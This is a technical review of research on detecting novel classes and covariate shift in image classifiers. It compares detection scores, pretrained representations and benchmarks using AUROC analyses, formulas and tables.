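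Vaze and colleagues offer a second explanation, which does concern novel images. A logit is the product of a class's weight vector and the image's representation, so a longer representation can produce a larger logit. During training on six CIFAR-10 classes, the representations of known images grew much longer than those of unseen classes. Training rewards long representations for images the network can classify and short ones for ambiguous images. If novel images are ambiguous to the network, their representations stay short and their logits low. This explains why the maximum logit works on these splits, but the explanation doesn't cover a novel image that is unambiguous to the network, such as a fox it can't distinguish from a dog.

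### Where the correlation ends

Vaze and colleagues noticed that the trend was less clear at very high accuracies. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) looked at this more closely in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, using 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-1K that differ only in training method. They tested 21 familiarity scores on each network with eight novel datasets.

AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, and then fell slightly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. Over all the networks it was 0.04, so accuracy alone predicted almost nothing about AUROC. Many of the networks below the standard level were trained adversarially, which teaches a network to resist deliberately altered images but lowers its accuracy. Many of those above it were trained with recipes that, for example, blend two training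 images into one. According to Krumpl and colleagues, aggressive recipes of this kind narrow the range of the largest logits, so those of known and novel images overlap more.

Their results also suggest a simple reason why accuracy and AUROC often rise together. Let $a$ be closed-set accuracy, $A_r$ the AUROC for separating correctly classified known images from novel ones, and $A_w$ the same for misclassified known images. Then

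$$\text{AUROC}=a\,A_r+(1-a)\,A_w$$

For the softmax score, $A_r$ was 90.7% and $A_w$ was 67.7%. Raising accuracy from 70% to 80% would raise AUROC from 83.8% to 86.1%, even if neither $A_r$ nor $A_w$ changed. The gain would come from having fewer misclassified images, which are harder to separate from novel ones, and not from any improvement in detecting novelty. For nearest-neighbour distance, the gap between $A_r$ and $A_w$ was only 5 points, so the same increase in accuracy would add half a point. For GRAM, a score based on statistics from many layers of the network, it would add nothing.

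This effect explains only part of the gain in AUROC. If the same softmax gap applied to TinyImageNet, the 20-point rise in accuracy between the first and fifth rows of the table above would account for about 4.6 of the 13.4 points of AUROC. Krumpl and colleagues also found that $A_r$ and $A_w$ each rose and then fell with accuracy, so something besides the number of misclassified images was changing. A method can also gain accuracy while losing AUROC, as LaplacianShot did in few-shot episodes.

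### Pretrained networks without further training

A stricter test of a representation uses known classes that it was not trained on. The detector gets labelled images of those classes only for comparison, much as in a few-shot episode.

*Semantic Novelty Detection via Relational Reasoning* (Cappio Borlino, Bucci and Tommasi, 2022) introduced ReSeND, which learns a representation to detect unseen classes. It takes pairs of ImageNet-1K images and estimates a similarity $\sigma$ between 0 and 1 for each pair. Training minimises $\sum(\sigma-l)^2$, where $l$ is 1 if the two images share a class and 0 otherwise. To score a new image, ReSeND compares it with the prototype of each known class, applies softmax to the similarities and takes the largest value.

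The researchers tested on textures and objects whose classes are not among ImageNet-1K's labels, which rules out labelled training on the unseen classes. ReSeND had a higher AUROC than an ordinary ResNet classifier scored by distance to the nearest prototype: 69.1% against 67.8% on textures, 78.0% against 71.0% on photographs of objects, 73.5% against 65.1% on paintings, and 62.3% against 55.3% on sketches. Its average lead was about 6 points, but it changed both the representation and the way of comparing images.

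*Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi, 2024) introduced OODDB, a benchmark built from five datasets of textures, aerial photographs, scenes, car models and everyday objects. About half of each dataset's classes are known and the rest are unseen. A later version of ReSeND averaged 66.0%, while an ordinary ResNet-101 classifier averaged 67.8% with nearest-neighbour distance. Scaling each representation to length 1 raised the classifier's average to 72.0%. Some of ReSeND's original lead may therefore have come from using a weak scoring method for the models it was compared with.

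Vaze and colleagues found the length of a representation useful, which also seems to conflict with the gain from scaling, but the networks in the two tests had learned different things. In the open-set splits, the network was trained on the known classes, so a long vector suggests a known class. In OODDB, a long vector suggests something like an ImageNet class, and length can mislead because the known classes are different.

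The best representation in OODDB came from DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained on 142 million unlabelled images. With nearest-neighbour distance and no further training, it averaged 79.8% AUROC, against 73.0% for the best network trained only on ImageNet-1K. Representing each known class by ten cluster centres raised this to 81.5%. FPR95 was still 62.6%, so a threshold that accepts 95% of known-class images would also accept most images of unseen classes. Further training on the known classes had a larger effect than the choice of pretrained network, raising DINOv2's AUROC to 88.6% and narrowing its lead over networks pretrained on less data.

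This further training was less clearly useful when the labelled and test images had different styles, such as photographs and clip art. With labelled images from five styles and test images from a sixth, AUROC rose from 71.3% to 74.8%, but FPR95 worsened from 80.8% to 83.2%.

Newer models have raised the scores again. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tested three sizes of DINOv3 without further training or class labels. One of its detection scores is the Mahalanobis distance to a single average of all known images. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the representations of known images and checks whether a new representation behaves typically under it. ImageNet-200 consists of 200 ImageNet classes.

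| Known / novel | Score | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | Mahalanobis | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 86.4% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| ImageNet-200 / SSB-hard | Mahalanobis | 71.4% | 79.5% | 86.5% |
| ImageNet-200 / SSB-hard | ReSCOPED | 61.7% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet-200 / NINCO | Mahalanobis | 70.0% | 80.0% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet-200 / NINCO | ReSCOPED | 61.2% | 83.8% | 91.0% |

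A single Gaussian fitted to DINOv3's representation reaches 97.0% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where DiffPath and UFCOD scored close to chance. Using a larger model helped most when the unseen classes resembled the known ones. The large model did slightly worse than the small one on house numbers, which the small model already detected almost perfectly.

### Unseen classes in the pretraining data

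Another possible explanation for these results is that the network may have seen the benchmark's held-out classes during pretraining and learned what they look like. Vaze and colleagues raised this about their own results. Their vision transformer departed from the accuracy trend on ImageNet, but it had benefited from pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which contains the "unseen" classes.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) plotted the softmax score's AUROC against accuracy for 54 networks, with ImageNet-1K as the known set. On the benchmark *ImageNet-OOD*, whose novel images come from ImageNet-21K, AUROC rose with accuracy among the weaker networks. Among the best networks, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K had much higher AUROC than the others, although their accuracy was hardly different. Exposure to the unseen classes during pretraining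 is a natural explanation, since accuracy can't account for the gap.

But ImageNet-21K also contains thousands of other classes, and learning those may help too. The results from OODDB are mixed. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K averaged 70.7%, hardly more than the 70.5% of a smaller one trained on ImageNet-1K. But BiT, a large convolutional network that also learned from ImageNet-21K, reached 76.7%. A cleaner experiment would pretrain the same network twice on the same number of images and classes, once with the test's unseen classes included and once with different classes in their place.

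Pretraining on images similar to the novel ones doesn't always improve detection. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) studies this case. Detection became much worse when the novel images had low linear separability in the network's representation, meaning that flat boundaries separated them poorly. How often this happened depended on the pretraining method. The paper recommends scores that use the representation directly and don't depend on the boundaries between known classes.

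The type of exposure probably matters as well. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K with labels trains a network to tell the unseen classes apart from the known ones. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn without labels, so their training includes at most unlabelled images of those classes. Choosing test classes outside ImageNet-1K, as the ReSeND paper does, ensures that networks trained on that dataset have had no labelled exposure to them, but it doesn't ensure this for a network trained on hundreds of millions of images.

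### Features that a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues accept that extensive pretraining usually helps, but they argue that better representations can't solve the underlying problem. A classifier learns whatever features separate its known classes from each other, and those features need not separate the known classes from other classes.

The simplest example is a ResNet-18 that learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy. When dogs were the novel images, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Features such as fur and legs are enough to separate a cat from an airplane or a truck, and dogs have them too. In a second example, a small network that had learned to tell cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks, with the same confidence as it had for real trucks.

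Li and colleagues measured how much of the error in larger networks comes from missing features. They trained a linear classifier to separate the representations of known images from those of novel images, then tested it on other images from the same groups. This reference classifier has a large advantage over an ordinary detector, which never gets examples of the novel images. If even it can't separate the groups, the researchers call the groups' features indistinguishable.

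They then measured the effect of irrelevant features. A representation has hundreds of dimensions or more, and the Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in all of them, including many that have nothing to do with novelty. Li and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images vary most, on known and novel images together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC. With $A_M$ for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, $A_S$ for the version with selected directions and $A_L$ for the linear reference, the error splits into three parts:

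$$1-A_M=\underbrace{(1-A_L)}_{\text{indistinguishable}}+\underbrace{(A_S-A_M)}_{\text{irrelevant}}+\underbrace{(A_L-A_S)}_{\text{other}}$$

For four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, selecting the directions raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed almost all of the gap to the linear reference. Much of the needed information was therefore present, but the distance did not capture it.

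This selection depends on the novel images, so a real detector can't make it. The 32 directions that worked best for *ImageNet-OOD* raised AUROC there but lowered it on Textures and iNaturalist.

A different weakness of scores based on logits is that they measure uncertainty about the label. A photograph of a desk may contain several known objects, so the classifier spreads probability across several labels even though nothing in the picture is new. When Li and colleagues compared such images with *ImageNet-OOD*, AUROC was only about 0.6. Conversely, networks often assigned high confidence to pictures of striped patterns, which belong to no ImageNet-1K class, and the scores detected that class about as well as chance.

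These errors fell slowly as model size increased. On *ImageNet-OOD*, indistinguishable features still caused more than 5% error in the largest DINOv2 model. The best of six common scores remained below the linear reference for every model. Selecting the directions closed much of the gap between them too.

### Is the remaining error irreducible?

A nonlinear detector can have a lower error than the linear reference, so Li and colleagues overstate their case when they call the reference's error irreducible and write that no feature-based method can avoid it. Suppose the representation is a single number, with the known classes, cats and dogs, at −1 and 1 and the unseen class, foxes, at 0. A linear score can only rise or fall along the line, so it ranks one known class above the foxes and the other below them. Its AUROC is 50%, and the "irreducible" error is therefore 50%. The distance to the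 nearest known class is 1 for every fox and 0 for every cat and dog, so it separates the foxes from the known classes perfectly.

The true limit for a representation $z$ comes from the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{p(z\mid\text{known})}{p(z\mid\text{novel})}$$

No score computed from $z$ alone can have a higher AUROC than this ratio. A linear classifier matches it only in special cases, such as two Gaussian distributions with the same covariance. The 5% for DINOv2 is therefore an upper estimate of the error that overlapping features cause. Even the best score would make some errors if the novel images included mislabelled pictures of known classes.

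The dog experiment has a similar gap. The Mahalanobis distance fails, with an AUROC of 0.537, and a plot of the two main directions shows dogs and cats overlapping almost completely. The remaining directions could still contain a difference. Training the linear reference on those dogs and cats would test this directly.

The claim is more accurate in practice than as worded, since none of the six scores beat the linear reference, even though some of them are non-linear. A detector that has to work without examples of foxes can't use a curved boundary that requires them. The limit applies only to a fixed representation, and a network that learns to distinguish more kinds of animal could lower it.

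Other remedies that Li and colleagues tested worked only partly. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an "other" class. It then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. Methods that measure uncertainty about the network's weights got worse at detection as the training data from the known classes grew, because that uncertainty shrinks with more data whether or not new classes exist.

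Outlier exposure had a clearer benefit. When CIFAR-10 was the known set and the sample outliers came from a version of TinyImageNet, it improved detection on most of the novel datasets, though not on MNIST digits. But it lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and by more than 10% on corrupted or otherwise altered images of known classes. That loss would matter more in a photo app that must still recognise a blurred cat than in a system that only has to reject unseen classes.

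Li and colleagues also found high error rates on text. They used a BART language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on image captions, four scores had an FPR95 of 95.0% to 95.7%, about the same as the 95% that random scores would give. But SNLI has the same three labels as BART's training data, so accepting its sentences is a mistake only if the aim is to detect a new source. On QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia, FPR95 is 82.6% to 88.4% in the paper's table but above 92% in its main text.

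A stronger representation can greatly improve the detection of held-back classes in text. Barkley and colleagues tested detection on requests to a digital assistant, where the novel requests had purposes outside the known list. The label-free Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 79.1% with the 2018 language model BERT and 90.3% with Qwen3-4B, a much newer and larger model.

### Separating the three causes

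A higher AUROC can come from the representation, from the score computed on it, or from exposure to the unseen classes in pretraining. Isolating one requires holding the other two fixed.

| Cause | Change only | Keep the same | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | The network's size or training method | Score and pretraining images | 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-1K (Krumpl and colleagues) |
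| Score | The formula or the final layer | Network | Final layers on the same DINOv3 representation |
| Exposure | Whether pretraining includes the unseen classes | Network, score, amount and variety of data | Networks with and without ImageNet-21K (Li and colleagues) |

The comparison of three DINOv3 model sizes also belongs in the first row if the models were pretrained on the same images, as models of one family usually are. Even then, a larger model may retain more about the unseen classes from those images, so exposure to these classes in pretraining could contribute to a gain from size.

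Comparisons of scores are the easiest to run because they need only one network. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) compares nine scores on five novel datasets. ViM's average AUROC is 4.2 points higher than the softmax score's. ViM leads by 5.2 points on iNaturalist but trails by 0.4 on the hard set of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Working with a ResNet-50's representation, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance with one that treats all directions alike. AUROC on *ImageNet-OOD* rose at every step, even though the Gaussian model fitted the known images less and less well.

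How much a score helps depends on the representation it is used with. In the analysis by Krumpl and colleagues, the pairing of network and score explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. With DINOv3, averaged over SSB-hard and NINCO, the Mahalanobis distance was 9.3 points better than ReSCOPED on the small model, 3.7 points worse on the base model and 0.5 points better on the large one. A paper that tested only the base model would have reported a gain from ReSCOPED, the more complicated score, that disappears on the large model.

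Many published gains come from changing the representation, its exposure to the test classes and the detection method all at once, and the lead of the CLIP-based method UTL over OSLO may be one of them. Comparing UTL with plain nearest-neighbour distance on CLIP's representation, in the same episodes, would measure how much UTL's own method adds. Measuring the effect of exposure would require a version of CLIP trained without images of the test classes, which is far more expensive to produce.

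## Whether the gains carry over to other kinds of detection

A detector's gain on unseen classes can carry over to another kind of detection in three ways. Its AUROC may stay high, it may keep its lead over other detectors even if every AUROC falls, or its network may still support better detection than the network it replaced. Suppose two detectors have AUROCs of 90% and 85% on unseen classes, but 65% and 60% on blurred pictures of known classes. The first detector keeps its 5-point lead, even though its AUROC falls by 25 points.

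### What a representation leaves out

A familiarity score computed from a representation can only use what the representation contains. If a network maps two images to the same vector, no score can tell them apart:

$$\phi(x)=\phi(x')\;\Rightarrow\; S(\phi(x))=S(\phi(x'))\quad\text{for every }S$$

Training a classifier encourages this kind of information loss. A classifier of cats and dogs should give the same answer by day and by night, and one way to do that is to drop lighting from the representation. If the network dropped it completely, day and night pictures of the same animals would get identical scores. The AUROC for detecting night pictures would then be exactly 50%, however well the detector rejected unseen classes such as foxes.

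Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Adding a few black pixels to an image creates an obvious anomaly in the image but hardly affects the network's representation or output, whereas an adversarial change is almost invisible but drastically alters the representation.

Jaziri and colleagues also prove a limit on any single score. As long as different images can share a score, there are different distributions of images with exactly the same distribution of scores. If foxes and blurred cats both score around 0.4, a detector can flag both but cannot tell which is which. That matters if a fox means a class should be added but a blurred cat means the lens needs cleaning. The proof shows only that such distributions exist, so the experiments are more informative about real shifts. With CIFAR-10 as the known set, several detectors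 separated the known images well from butterflies, handwritten digits and altered CIFAR-10 images. But the scores of these other groups overlapped heavily with one another, and Jaziri and colleagues could not reliably identify an image's group from its score.

Real networks are rarely completely invariant, and their earlier layers may keep what the last one discards. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a detector called SAID on this idea. A sparse autoencoder learns to encode a vector as a list of numbers, most of them zero, from which it can reconstruct the original. SAID trains one for each of several layers, using only known images, and stores the average code $\mu_{c,l}$ of each class $c$ at each layer $l$. For a new image with predicted class $\hat c$ and codes $z_l$, the familiarity score is the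 average cosine similarity over the set of layers $L$:

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\frac{z_l\cdot\mu_{\hat c,l}}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert\mu_{\hat c,l}\rVert}$$

With a vision transformer, adding earlier layers to the last one raised AUROC on every dataset, whether the images showed new classes or known classes with a changed appearance. ImageNet-C's corrupted images were easier to detect in earlier layers, while NINCO's unseen classes were easiest to detect in the last. Invariance would produce this pattern, because discarding blur and noise can help a classifier, but discarding the differences between classes does not. ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, toys and other renditions of known classes, was also easiest to detect in the last layer, so that layer had not discarded style.

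SAID had the best average AUROC of eight methods on both kinds of shift, with both a vision transformer and a ResNet-50. On the unseen-class tests with the transformer, it averaged 92.4%, compared with 89.4% for the Mahalanobis distance. About 87% of that lead came from tests on images of textures, handwritten digits, clothing and COVID-19 patients' medical scans, which look nothing like most ImageNet pictures. On SSB-hard, SAID tied with the relative Mahalanobis distance at 72.6%, and on NINCO it led by 0.1 points. With the ResNet-50, it scored 64.3% on SSB-hard, while the maximum logit scored 72.5%. SAID works on both kinds of shift, but its advantage is mostly in detecting large changes in appearance.

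In the same experiments, the benefit of a new network depended heavily on the detection score. Replacing the ResNet-50 with the transformer raised the Mahalanobis distance's average on the unseen-class tests from 74.0% to 89.4% but lowered the energy score's average from 87.1% to 70.8%.

### Outlier exposure on small and large tests

Wang and colleagues found that methods mostly rank alike on the small tests of open-set recognition and OOD detection. Outlier exposure, which also trains on images from outside the known classes, looked like the strongest case of gains carrying over. With the maximum logit as the score, it raised average AUROC from 94.4% to 98.6% on six foreign datasets and from 90.3% to 93.6% on four open-set splits. But on TinyImageNet, the hardest split, AUROC fell from 81.3% to 80.2%.

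The gain mostly disappeared at a larger scale. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with sample outliers from either Places or YFCC15M, a set of about 15 million Flickr photographs. They tested the networks on the Semantic Shift Benchmark and on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, where the detector had to reject the altered pictures. The table averages the results for individual datasets, all scored with the maximum logit.

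| Training | Unseen ImageNet classes | Unseen birds, cars and aircraft | Altered known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.7% | 86.2% | 77.3% |
| Outliers from Places | 79.0% | 81.7% | 71.2% |
| Outliers from YFCC15M | 76.0% | 73.6% | 73.1% |

Outliers from Places slightly improved detection of unseen ImageNet classes and worsened detection everywhere else. The larger and more varied collection worsened detection in all three columns, by almost 13 points on birds, cars and aircraft.

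To explain this, Wang and colleagues measured how close the sample outliers were to the novel test images. For each of $n$ novel images, they took the average distance to its $K$ nearest sample outliers in the representation, then averaged over the images:

$$D=\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d\big(z_i,z_{i,(k)}\big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the representation of novel image $i$ and $z_{i,(k)}$ is that of its $k$-th nearest outlier. AUROC fell as $D$ rose. In the small tests, the sample outliers were 300,000 varied images, and the nearest neighbours of the novel images examined were among them. This was not consistently true in the large tests. Using YFCC15M in the small tests did not improve on the 300,000 images, which also suggests that the outliers' similarity to the test images matters more than their number. Outlier exposure therefore seems to teach a network to recognise particular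 kinds of novelty, and the benefit depends on the same kinds appearing in the test.

A different change to training shows that even the two fields' small tests can give conflicting results. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, raised the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 95.5% to 95.8%. The energy score's average barely changed on the open-set splits, going from 90.3% to 90.6%, but it fell from 94.5% to 83.5% on the foreign datasets, a drop that testing only on open-set splits would have missed. On those foreign datasets, the softmax score went from 1.1 points below the energy score to 4.3 points above it.

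### The same scores on both kinds of shift

To separate the two shifts, Wang and colleagues distinguish semantic attributes, such as the shape of a bird's beak, which determine an image's class, from covariate attributes, such as the background, which can vary without changing the class. Training teaches a classifier to respond to semantic attributes and ignore covariate ones, so the researchers see no reason to expect it to respond the same way to both shifts.

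Their results with an ordinary ResNet-50 support this. On unseen ImageNet classes and birds, the softmax score averaged 80.7% and the energy score 80.6%. On covariate shift, which also included birds pasted onto unusual backgrounds, softmax averaged 75.5% and energy 78.1%. The energy score's advantage came entirely from detecting changes in appearance, which fits *ImageNet-OOD*'s finding that newer scores hardly beat softmax when appearance stays the same.

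Whether that advantage is useful depends on what the system should do with a changed picture of a known class. Wang and colleagues propose outlier-aware accuracy (OAA), which counts a decision as correct in two cases: the system accepts an image and labels it correctly, or it rejects a shifted image that the classifier would have mislabelled. At a given threshold,

$$\text{OAA}=\frac{\#\{\text{accepted, right label}\}+\#\{\text{shifted, rejected, wrong label}\}}{\#\{\text{all test images}\}}$$

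Suppose a test contains one ordinary cat and two blurred ones. The classifier labels the ordinary cat and the first blurred cat correctly but calls the second a dog. Accepting all three images gives an OAA of 2/3. Rejecting both blurred cats also gives 2/3, because one of them was labeled correctly. Rejecting only the second gives 1. A detector that rejects both would still score well on AUROC for detecting covariate shift.

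Averaged over thresholds, OAA was 0.661 for the softmax score, 0.658 for the maximum logit and 0.655 for the energy score, the reverse of their order on AUROC for covariate shift. The differences are tiny, and the average includes many thresholds that nobody would choose. Still, the results don't suggest that the energy score's extra rejections were mostly images the classifier got wrong. Outlier exposure with YFCC15M did worse, at 0.623 with softmax and 0.611 with each of the other two scores.

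### Tuned on new classes, tested on changed appearance

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) offers some of the clearest evidence that the gains carry over to other kinds of detection. Its method, PLF, is a form of feature shaping, which alters each number in the representation before the network's last layer computes the logits. ReAct, an earlier feature-shaping method, caps large values. PLF passes each number through a function made of three straight segments and then computes the energy score. Seven parameters set the segments' slopes, breakpoints and heights.

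Mondal and colleagues chose PLF's parameters for ImageNet by maximising AUROC on 5,000 known images and 1,763 images of other classes from OpenImage-O. They then tested PLF with the same parameters on eight sets of covariate-shifted images, including corrupted pictures, artistic renditions, adversarially altered pictures and AI-generated ones. PLF ranked first of 21 methods on unseen classes, with an average AUROC of 89.0%, and second on covariate shift, with 71.2%. Its high rank carried over, but its AUROC was almost 18 points lower on covariate shift.

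The ranking of the other methods carried over less well. The rank correlation between the two kinds of test, calculated from the published averages, is 0.68. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before applying softmax, rose from twelfth to first. SHE, which compares an image's representation with stored patterns for each class, fell from seventh to sixteenth.

PLF's lead over the plain energy score also shrank, from 5.0 points on unseen classes to 2.2 on covariate shift. Two thirds of the 2.2 points came from one dataset of images generated by BigGAN, where AUROC rose from worse than chance (42.4%) to slightly better than chance (54.0%). On the other seven datasets, the average gain was 0.9 points, and PLF did slightly worse than the energy score on four of them, so only a small part of the tuning's benefit carried over.

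Mondal and colleagues test whether a detector rejects every shifted image. PLF's AUROC on ImageNet-C was 84.7%. If scores were normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary known images would reject about 42% of the corrupted ones, including some that the classifier labels correctly. All of those rejections would be errors in a full-spectrum test, where a detector has to accept known classes in any style or condition. A method that ranks high on one of these tests because of how it handles shifted images may therefore do badly on the other.

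### Three harder tests for CLIP

*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) tests how well results on the usual CLIP tests hold up when the classes are more similar, when known and novel images both change in appearance, and when the images come from practical applications. It uses a separate benchmark for each condition.

The known and unseen images in ImageNet-X come from the same source and differ only in class. The benchmark sorts ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 558 groups by their direct parent in the WordNet hierarchy, then splits each group between known and unseen. Dalmatians are known, for example, and Great Pyrenees dogs are unseen. This gives 500 known and 500 unseen classes, with 25,000 test images in each set. The split does not guarantee that every unseen class has a close relative among the known classes, because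 with 1,000 classes in 558 groups, at least 116 groups must contain only one class.

ImageNet-FS-X is a full-spectrum version that adds pictures from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs of the same classes) and splits them all into known and unseen classes by the same list. In earlier full-spectrum tests, only known classes appeared in these altered forms, so appearance and class changed together. In ImageNet-FS-X, a detector has to accept a drawing of a known class and reject a drawing of an unseen one.

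Wilds-FS-X applies the design to two datasets with natural changes in conditions. For iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera pictures, Noda and colleagues chose 91 animal classes at random as known and used the other 90, along with frames containing no animal, as novel. The covariate shift is a change of camera location. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 types of building and land use, with 31 known and 31 novel, and the covariate shift is a change of year.

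They compared nine methods. Four learned from labelled images, with CoOp, LoCoOp and NegPrompt using 16 per class and IDPrompt using one per class. NegLabel, EOE, CLIPN, NegPrompt and IDPrompt use extra words or prompts to represent novel inputs. The "far" column pools iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, and the "near" column pools SSB-hard and NINCO. All 1,000 ImageNet classes are known in both.

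| Method | Far | Near | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5% | 63.7% | 74.3% | 68.8% | 76.4% | 52.8% |
| GL-MCM | 92.1% | 67.4% | 75.4% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 52.9% |
| NegLabel | 94.8% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 68.5% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| EOE | 93.1% | 67.9% | 77.1% | 71.8% | 62.7% | 55.5% |
| CLIPN | 93.8% | 82.5% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 61.6% | 55.9% |
| CoOp | 92.4% | 67.5% | 76.6% | 69.4% | 71.4% | 56.4% |
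| *LoCoOp* | 93.5% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 68.4% | 65.5% | 56.0% |
| NegPrompt | 92.7% | 76.9% | 81.0% | 75.1% | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| IDPrompt | 90.4% | 60.4% | 67.4% | 62.3% | 60.2% | 51.4% |

All nine methods score above 90% on the far test, within 4.5 points of one another, but none reaches 90% on any other test. NegLabel ranks first on the far test, eighth on ImageNet-X and first again on iWildCam, while NegPrompt ranks first on ImageNet-X and last on iWildCam. NegLabel's word list may explain its fall on ImageNet-X. The method picks the words farthest from the known names, which works well when the novel images show plants or textures but probably leaves out the names of other dog breeds.

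### Why one ranking held and another did not

ImageNet-FS-X adds covariate shift to ImageNet-X. This lowered every method's AUROC by 4 to 7 points but mostly preserved the ranking of methods. Noda and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two benchmarks and conclude that the ranking stays consistent as long as the semantic shift is unchanged.

Some of that agreement is built into the test. ImageNet-FS-X keeps the original images and adds about the same number of altered ones, both known and novel. About a quarter of its pairs therefore match an ordinary known image with an ordinary novel one, exactly as in ImageNet-X. If $A$ is the AUROC on those pairs and $B$ the average on the rest,

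$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{FS-X}}\approx\tfrac14A+\tfrac34B$$

For MCM, $A$ is 74.3% and the total is 68.8%, so $B$ is about 67.0%. The true loss on the new pairs is therefore about 7 points, compared with 5.5 in the table. Computing the rank correlation on $B$ alone would test more strictly whether the ranking stays the same.

Noda and colleagues also report that methods trained on labelled images lose more under covariate shift. The difference is small, with average losses of 5.9 points for those four methods and 5.3 for the other five. CLIPN, which uses no labelled images, had the largest loss of any method. Comparisons between methods that use the same score support the claim better. CoOp lost 7.2 points, while MCM, which uses the same score, lost 5.5. LoCoOp and GL-MCM also share a score, and LoCoOp lost 5.3 points to GL-MCM's 4.6.

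The methods ranked differently on iWildCam than on the ImageNet tests. The rank correlation between iWildCam and ImageNet-X, calculated from the table's underlying figures, is about −0.43, and the correlation between iWildCam and the far test is 0.12. With only nine methods, neither value is distinguishable from zero, so the ImageNet results seem to be no useful guide to performance on wildlife cameras. The correlation between ImageNet-X and FMoW is higher, at 0.62, but it means little because the best AUROC on FMoW is 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

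Accuracy was also a poor predictor of AUROC. On iWildCam images from familiar camera locations, CLIP labelled 7.6% of the known animals correctly without labelled examples, and *LoCoOp* labelled 45.4%. Yet *LoCoOp*'s AUROC was 65.5%, against 76.4% for CLIP scored with MCM. Part of this gap comes from the scoring method, because Noda and colleagues scored *LoCoOp* with GL-MCM. Switching the untrained model from MCM to GL-MCM lowers AUROC by 4.0 points, and learning the prompt lowers it by another 7.0. When both models are scored with MCM, CoOp's learned prompt lowers AUROC by 5.1 points.

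CoOp and *LoCoOp* change only the prompts, so the image representation is the same before and after this training. Any information that separated the unseen animals from the known ones is still there, but the new class vectors use it less well. The novel images also include empty frames, and a single AUROC can't show whether the drop came from those or from unfamiliar animals.

The relationship is reversed on FMoW, where *LoCoOp* raised accuracy from 20.1% to 38.6% and AUROC from 52.9% to 56.0%. CoOp produced similar gains. Learning to classify the known classes better can therefore help or hurt detection, and the ImageNet results can't be used to predict which. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that the directions in the representation that worked best for one set of novel images made detection worse on others.

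### When known and novel images change together

Fog affects images of known and novel classes alike. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* corrupts both kinds of image and compares the results with those from clean versions of the same tests. The table shows AUROC averaged over five novel datasets, with ImageNet as the known set and severe versions of 15 kinds of corruption.

| Detector | Clean | Both corrupted |
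|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis | 91.0% | 50.7% |
| ViM | 87.6% | 30.3% |
| Softmax | 86.9% | 72.8% |
| ODIN | 81.9% | 80.0% |
| DART | 96.1% | 89.1% |

The relative Mahalanobis distance was the best of 19 existing detectors on clean images and no better than guessing on corrupted ones. ODIN ranked fourteenth on clean images but first on corrupted ones. ViM's AUROC of 30.3% means that it judged the novel image more familiar than the known one in about 70% of pairs. The paper suggests that statistics collected from clean training images become misleading once every test image has changed.

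The paper's own method, DART, collects its statistics from the test images. It processes them in batches and keeps two prototypes at each of several layers, one for known images and one for novel ones. If $d_I$ is an image's distance to the known prototype and $d_O$ its distance to the novel one, its familiarity score at that layer is

$$S(x)=\frac{d_O}{d_I+d_O}$$

DART has no labels, so it uses softmax scores to divide the first batch into probable known and probable novel images, and takes the average of each group as a prototype. For every later batch, it divides the images by their current scores, computes new averages, and moves each prototype a fifth of the way towards its new average. In a given layer, an image at distance 3 from the known prototype and 6 from the novel one scores 0.67. The final score is the mean over layers.

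DART's success shows that the networks kept the information that distinguishes the classes under corruption, but detectors with fixed statistics failed to use it. DART also helped with CLIP's representation, where its AUROC under corruption was 96.3%, compared with 81.4% for MCM and 84.2% for LoCoOp.

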